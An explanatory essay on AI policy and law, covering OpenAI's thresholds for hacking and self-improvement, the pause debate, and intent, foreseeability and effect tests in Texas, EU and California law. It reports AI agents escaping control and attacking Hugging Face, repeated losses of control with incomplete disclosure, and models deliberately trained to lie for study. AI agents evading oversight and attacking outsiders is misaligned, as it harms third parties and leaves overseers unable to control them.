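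OpenAI also required its strictest security for work involving "Astra or cyber models". The name "cyber models" suggests models trained for security work. If so, OpenAI was applying the same precautions to models built for hacking tasks and to a general model that had become good at them. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

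### Automated AI research as a goal and a danger

OpenAI openly wants another of the abilities on its list. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, includes "building an automated AI researcher" in the first of the company's three main goals. *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target date. The company says it has already built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

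The same document reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, summarizes this as agents doing three days' work for every one by humans. That overstates the figure, which measures how long the agents ran and is weak evidence of how much they achieved. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

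The danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for it, as it does for hacking.

| | Hacking | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 |
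| What OpenAI requires at High | Security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Security controls |
| Critical threshold | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
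| What OpenAI requires at Critical | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | The same |

At the High threshold, OpenAI requires less for the ability it is trying to build. This could be favouritism, or it could reflect when the danger arises. A criminal can use a hacking model immediately, whereas the danger from a research assistant lies mostly in the later models it helps to create. OpenAI treats the High threshold as a warning to prepare for "when we reach Critical self-improvement", which suggests it expects to get there.

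Progress at five times the 2024 speed would be dangerous partly because testing might not keep up. In OpenAI's example, developing a new generation of models takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 speed. If thorough safety testing takes six weeks, testers would have finished well before the next generation arrived at the old speed. At the new speed, the company would train 13 generations in a year, and a team that tested them one at a time would finish testing only eight.

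OpenAI is working towards an automated researcher, a goal close to the point at which its own framework would require it to stop. The researcher would work under human supervision, while the framework's Critical threshold involves superhuman ability or a very large increase in speed. The company admits that it doesn't "yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement, and says that it shouldn't necessarily pursue a rapid version. It wants the automated researcher partly because the system could also work on safety.

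Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is warier of the goal. In a September 2026 essay, he wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main reason progress had suddenly accelerated, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that the industry should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". In November, he proposed a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The hazard is deliberate at both companies, because OpenAI aims to develop this ability and Anthropic at least knows that it is doing so. Despite that difference, a model that could run its own research programme would be equally dangerous at either company.

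### Flaws built in for study

Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to have a flaw, such as lying in certain situations, to find out whether their methods can detect or remove it. In a related practice, OpenAI measures dangerous abilities by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because refusals could hide what the model can do.

These models are fully deliberate hazards, since their makers want the dangerous property. Yet ten researchers might study a small model with a planted habit of lying, while a million people use a product with the same habit, which nobody has noticed. Giving deliberate hazards extra weight would raise the small model's priority, although the product exposes far more people. The experiment still carries some risk, because someone could steal the model or copy the training method, as with an enhanced virus in a vaccine laboratory.

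### The argument from purposeful development

The companies' frameworks don't give extra weight to dangers that people create on purpose, but some people think that society should do so for advanced AI as a whole. The argument has two premises about the companies and one about priorities:

1. Companies are building advanced AI on purpose.
2. The people in charge acknowledge that it could cause a catastrophe.
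3. A danger that people knowingly create deserves priority over an equally large danger that nobody chose.
4. Advanced AI therefore deserves priority over other dangers of the same size.

The first premise is easy to support, since OpenAI publishes its goals. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, says that many leading companies have the stated goal of building AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing such systems until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't sign, so the statement is poor evidence for the second premise.

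The developers' own words are better evidence. In September, Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned to the one that attacked Hugging Face, "could have caused catastrophic damage". He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind*, in which he calls for "extreme caution" and fears that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. In 2023, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

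These leaders know about a risk without being substantially certain of any harm, like the laboratory director who approves an experiment with a 5% chance of an epidemic. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Knowing about the risk is enough to make the hazard deliberate by the working definition. But it doesn't support the third premise, which needs a moral reason to rank one danger above another of equal size, because the moral arguments for extra weight mostly concern harm that somebody intends.

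Giving weight to what leaders acknowledge would also discourage them from speaking openly. Imagine that two companies each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and that only one of them publishes its fears. With a weight of 1.5, the open company would score 3% and the silent one 2%. Leaders' warnings are still useful as evidence about probability. They may know more than outsiders, though they may also have reasons to exaggerate how powerful their products are. (Amodei mentions that critics have accused Anthropic of hype.)

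### Aiming at ability

Developers can reply that they aim at ability, not harm. This seems true, and it is a good reason not to treat them like bombers. But it doesn't make their work a side-effect hazard, because the virus researchers could say the same.

Developers want some of AI's dangerous properties but not others. They want AI that can do research, and they know by now that their best models can hack, but they don't want models with goals of their own. The catastrophe that Amodei describes would need both great ability, which is deliberate, and misalignment, which is accidental. "Advanced AI" therefore doesn't fit wholly in either category, and a priority list would do better to list the abilities and the failures of control separately.

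A stronger version of the argument drops the moral premise and appeals to tractability, since people who choose to build something can also choose to build it differently or not at all. Amodei starts from the same idea, that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and concludes that careful companies should continue at a slower pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he complains that Amodei asserts without much argument that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for later systems, and notes that Anthropic's whole strategy depends on that assumption. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

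### Rivals who might continue

Amodei's main reason for not stopping is that others would build powerful AI anyway. He calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his passage about the delay, in which he says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leading company stopped for good and its nearest rival were three months behind, the most advanced models would arrive about three months later than otherwise.

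Lifland recommends the opposite response to the same rivalry. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he doesn't make slowing down conditional on it. Much of the disagreement is about whether displacement is fixed or governments can reduce it by making a deal.

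Displacement could be negative. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a careful company's practices because customers and job candidates ask for them. If Anthropic removed 10 units of risk from its own models and its example led rivals to remove another 2, displacement would be −20%. Mowshowitz accepts that rivals sometimes copy good practices, but points out that Anthropic also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. Overall, Anthropic could raise or lower the risk from rivals, and neither writer estimates by how much.

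OpenAI's framework also allows for displacement. If another developer releases a model with a High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that strict safeguards at one company prevent less harm once the same ability is available elsewhere. This makes sense for a single company, but if several adopted the same clause, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their safeguards.

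The best figures on displacement come from OpenAI, which reported that computing for experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after it imposed the Astra restrictions. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Astra-class models had therefore been using roughly a quarter of the total, which fell by only 2 or 3%. Researchers had found other uses for the machines. The danger presumably fell by much more than the computing did, since the other models were less capable. But restricting one model to slow AI is likely to move much of the effort to other models.

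### Institutions and resilience

A different reply is that developers' choices aren't the best place to intervene. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think human and organizational change will determine how fast it affects society, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences, in which resilience, "the most neglected component today", becomes central.

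This affects the ranking by changing how tractable the danger is, even if the danger is large. As with the laboratory and the factory, displacement can decide the order. If rivals would bring back most of the risk, slowing one developer might avert fewer deaths than helping hospitals keep working through cyberattacks. It might avert more if an international agreement held the rivals back too.

Resilience also makes a hazard's origin less important. Good backups help protect a hospital from an attack whether the hacking ability came from a model trained for it, a model that developed it unexpectedly, or a human expert. Such protection is valuable when nobody can predict which abilities will emerge.

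Its main weakness is that it is slow. Hospitals take years to replace their computers, and Amodei fears that self-improving AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously but doubt that it is so close. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. OpenAI's AI research intern doesn't contradict this result, because it works on well-defined tasks under human direction. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly as models improve, to get early warning if agents become capable of open-ended research.

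## Intent, foreseeability and effect in AI law

Safety frameworks like OpenAI's began as voluntary promises, but since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish one and follow it. Lawmakers who write such rules have to decide whether a developer's responsibility for what its system does depends on what the developer intended, what it should have foreseen, or only what happened. Texas, California and the European Union have recently made different choices, and often combine these tests in a single law.

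### Texas and the proof of intent

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* created the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its prohibitions depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, hurt others or commit crimes, or "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group. Two other prohibitions apply only if the developer's "sole intent" was to infringe constitutional rights, or to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes.

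The word "sole" makes evasion easy. The maker of an app that removes people's clothes from photographs could add a tool for changing their hair colour and say that the app was meant for both. The state's attorney general, who enforces the act, would then have to show that the second purpose was a sham. The legislature could have left the word out, as it did in the same section's ban on "intentionally" distributing a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while posing as a child.

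A system has a disparate impact if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone meant it to. Under the Texas act, disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". If a hiring program recommended 600 of every 1,000 men and 400 of every 1,000 equally qualified women, those figures alone wouldn't prove a violation. But the attorney general could use them alongside other evidence, such as an email in which a manager asks for fewer women.

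The outcome is less clear if the developer sees the figures and keeps selling the program. The act doesn't define "intent", so a court would have to decide which mental state it requires. American discrimination law often requires more than knowledge. In a 1979 case about a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means adopting a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. On that reading, a developer who tolerates a known bias doesn't break the Texas act, even though the hazard is deliberate in the sense that the developer knows about it.

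The first draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* was stricter. It used an effect test, defining algorithmic discrimination as any unlawful "differential treatment or impact". According to Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, the sponsor replaced that draft in March 2025 with a "soft-touch" bill that required intent.

The final act also gives a company 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. The company isn't liable if somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way, or if it discovers a violation through its own testing. The protection for testing removes a reason for wilful blindness, since a company that looks for problems doesn't create evidence against itself. Read literally, though, this protection would also cover a company that found a violation and did nothing.

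### How Europe's ban on manipulation came to cover effects

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have banned systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour" in a harmful way. Because this was a test of purpose, a company whose app manipulated people as a side effect of keeping them watching could have argued that it never intended to distort their behaviour.

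By November 2022, governments had added effects to the ban in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Parliament then widened the range of techniques and extended the ban to effects on groups, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

| Version of Article 5(1)(a) | Techniques | Link to the distorted behaviour |
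|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Subliminal | "in order to" |
| Council, 2022 | Subliminal | "with the objective to or the effect of" |
| Final act, 2024 | Subliminal, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" | "with the objective, or the effect" |

The final version still tests for more than effect. Algolia's *AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement, shows that negotiators also required the technique to impair people's ability to make an informed decision and to cause a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely, which brings in foreseeability, and the word "purposefully" brings back intent. Suppose a chatbot learns in training to flatter lonely users into buying upgrades, although nobody designed it to. The rule could apply even if its maker didn't intend the harm, but the maker could argue that the technique wasn't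 purposefully manipulative.

A company may also be unable to tell whether its product has a prohibited effect. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users, about 200 of whom would make a ruinous financial decision in a typical year without it. If the chatbot leads another 10 users to make one, the expected total rises to 210. But a count of that size typically varies by about 14 in either direction by chance, so the company couldn't detect the effect from the total. It might find the 10 cases by reading users' conversations, but only after release.

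### Foreseeable misuse and catastrophic risk

Elsewhere the AI Act relies on foreseeability. Once the relevant duties apply, providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will have to assess the risks of both the "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". (A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.) The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Foreseeable misuse is any other use that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Even if the provider states in the manual that the software is not for deciding dismissals, it must still consider that managers may use it that way.

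However, a system's intended purpose often determines whether it counts as high-risk, which gives providers a reason to understate that purpose. An EU amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), guards against this for the safety components of products. Software used solely for convenience doesn't normally count as a safety component, but it does if its failure "would endanger health and safety". For example, a carmaker can't avoid the rules by calling a program a comfort feature if a software failure could disable the brakes.

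General-purpose models can do too many things to have one intended purpose. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable ones to assess risks that include "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and society. The EU's 2025 code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, lists four risks for every signatory to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control is included whether or not anyone intends it. Under the code, companies should consider a model's tendencies, such as seeking power, as well as its abilities. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the act on 2 August, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

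California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" without regard to the developer's aims. The term means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on an advanced model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

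The definition concerns a foreseeable *risk*, so the disaster itself can be unlikely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this with New York's proposed RAISE Act, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. California's test could cover both a 60% chance of killing 100 people and a 5% chance of killing 10,000. If "probable" means more likely than not, New York's would cover only the first, although the second has more expected deaths (500 rather than 60).

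It would leave out a model that contributed to one death in each of 1,000 separate incidents, however foreseeable they were. In this respect it resembles OpenAI's preference for tracking sudden harms over slow ones.

California can use a broad definition because it doesn't ban anything that meets it. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A company that treats a harmless model as risky mostly has to do extra paperwork, whereas under a ban it would lose the product.

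### The ban on nudification apps

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, followed a scandal over Grok, a general-purpose AI model. Tech Policy Press describes an "avalanche" of sexualized deepfakes of women and girls on the social network X after Grok gained picture-editing features in late December 2025. A ban limited to apps built to make fake nudes would not have covered Grok.

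The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act contained no such ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council introduced one in March 2026, focused on "nudifier apps", and that Parliament added its own version. In the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, the negotiator Michael McNamara called the result an "outright ban on AI nudification apps", a description that is too narrow in one way and too strong in another.

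The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. A provider may not put a system on the EU market if the system's "intended purpose" is to make such material. A provider also may not supply a system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

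The ban covers general tools without safeguards as well as tools built for abuse. It allows a general tool with good safeguards, even if a few images get past them. The regulation's preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. These measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

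Foreseeability here depends on the system's design, training, capabilities and features, which an inspector can examine without guessing at anyone's motives. An ability that emerged by accident can therefore count towards it. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report, so a developer who didn't foresee a misuse can't keep using that as an excuse after repeated complaints.

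The ban applies to deployers, who use a system professionally, only if they use it "for the purpose of" making the prohibited material, so an accidental image doesn't count. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes private use, so a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate would have to be held liable under other laws, such as criminal law.

It seems sensible to use different tests for providers and users. Users normally know what they are trying to make. A provider can't know every user's aims, but it can install one filter that covers every user, which probably makes it what Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider".

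Open-source models are a harder case, because the provider loses control once people download them. While the ban was still under negotiation, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a European advocacy group, argued that providers who take appropriate precautions shouldn't be liable when third parties misuse a system or break its safeguards. The final text partly reflects this view, since corrective measures have to be reasonable for the way a system was released. But a lot will depend on what counts as a "significant" modification. Deleting one line of code to switch off a filter is hardly significant, while retraining the model for a week probably is.

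### California's suit against OpenAI

The European ban depends on what a company should foresee before it releases a product. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what it should have foreseen before its AI agents attacked Hugging Face that July. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

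Bonta's argument doesn't depend on whether OpenAI wanted the attack. He alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, and that for weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

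In the complaint, Bonta says that OpenAI "knowingly" developed models without adequate safeguards, but he says only that it should have expected the attack. The allegation of knowledge may matter for his argument that OpenAI is a public nuisance. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for the nuisance of lead paint in homes, relying on evidence that they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing that it was hazardous. Bonta's other argument is that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its precautions.

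OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and, since the attack, has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

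If other labs had all identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly call it unforeseeable. But if they all took similar precautions, OpenAI can argue that its own were reasonable. Courts don't always accept that defence. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge who devised the economic test of carelessness, held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not equipping them with working radios, although most of the industry didn't either.

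Whether the attack was foreseeable also depends on how broadly one describes it. A company that tests hacking models with their safeguards removed should expect that one might eventually attack an outsider. It is much less obvious that anyone should have expected hundreds of agents to coordinate an attack on one company for two and a half days. Bonta needs the broad description, while OpenAI would prefer the narrow one. The broad one seems fairer here, because a properly isolated test environment would have prevented either kind of attack.

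Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, as well as restitution, the surrender of profits and civil penalties. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the total would be

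80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That would barely affect a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted 1 million misled users, the total would be $5 billion.

### One image model under three tests

Suppose a general image editor has 10 million users, and each month 1 in 1,000 of them makes five sexual fakes of real people. A smaller app, sold specifically for making such fakes, has 4,000 users who each make five a month.

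general editor: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 5 = 50,000 images a month

purpose-built app: 4,000 × 5 = 20,000 images a month

A purpose test removes the app but not the editor. In Texas, the editor's developer could point out that making fakes wasn't its sole intent and that others had misused its product. If half the app's users then moved to the editor, the total would fall only from 70,000 to 60,000.

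A foreseeability test like the EU's removes the app and requires the editor to have safeguards. With a filter that blocks 95% of the fakes, the editor's original users would produce 2,500 images and the newcomers 500, for a total of 3,000.

Under a strict effect test, which would ban any system that produces such images, those 3,000 would still break the law. If no filter were perfect, the company would have to withdraw the editor, and 9,990,000 people who had never misused it would lose it. (Article 5(1)(a) wouldn't normally apply, since making a fake image isn't the same as manipulating someone's decisions.)

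| | Purpose test | Foreseeability test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| App sold for making fakes | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| General editor without safeguards | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| General editor with good safeguards that sometimes fail | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Editor with an ability nobody could have expected | Allowed | Allowed until the misuse becomes known | Banned |

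Under the purpose test, an honest developer knows that it is complying, which matters most to small companies that can't afford lawyers. The public also loses almost nothing when an app built for abuse disappears. But in this example the test misses most of the harm, and developers can evade it by changing how they describe a product.

An effect test is much harder to evade, but it is a poor basis for a ban because nobody can be sure of complying in advance. It works better for reporting duties and compensation. If each of the 3,000 remaining images did $2,000 of harm, the editor's developer would owe the victims $6 million a month. The developer could keep the editor running if honest users valued it at more than that, and it would gain from every improvement to its filter. The drawback is that a company could keep harming people as long as it paid them, even if they never agreed to the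 amount.

The foreseeability test does best in this example, though companies have to guess what a regulator will consider "reasonable". The American policy on pathogen research combines all three tests but has a similar problem with the word "substantial". A judge who already knows about a disaster may also overestimate how predictable it was.

What a company should foresee depends partly on what has gone wrong elsewhere, so the foreseeability test becomes stricter as developers learn of each other's failures. For that to happen, developers have to publish their failures. According to Xinhua's report of Bonta's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 times it lost control of its agents.
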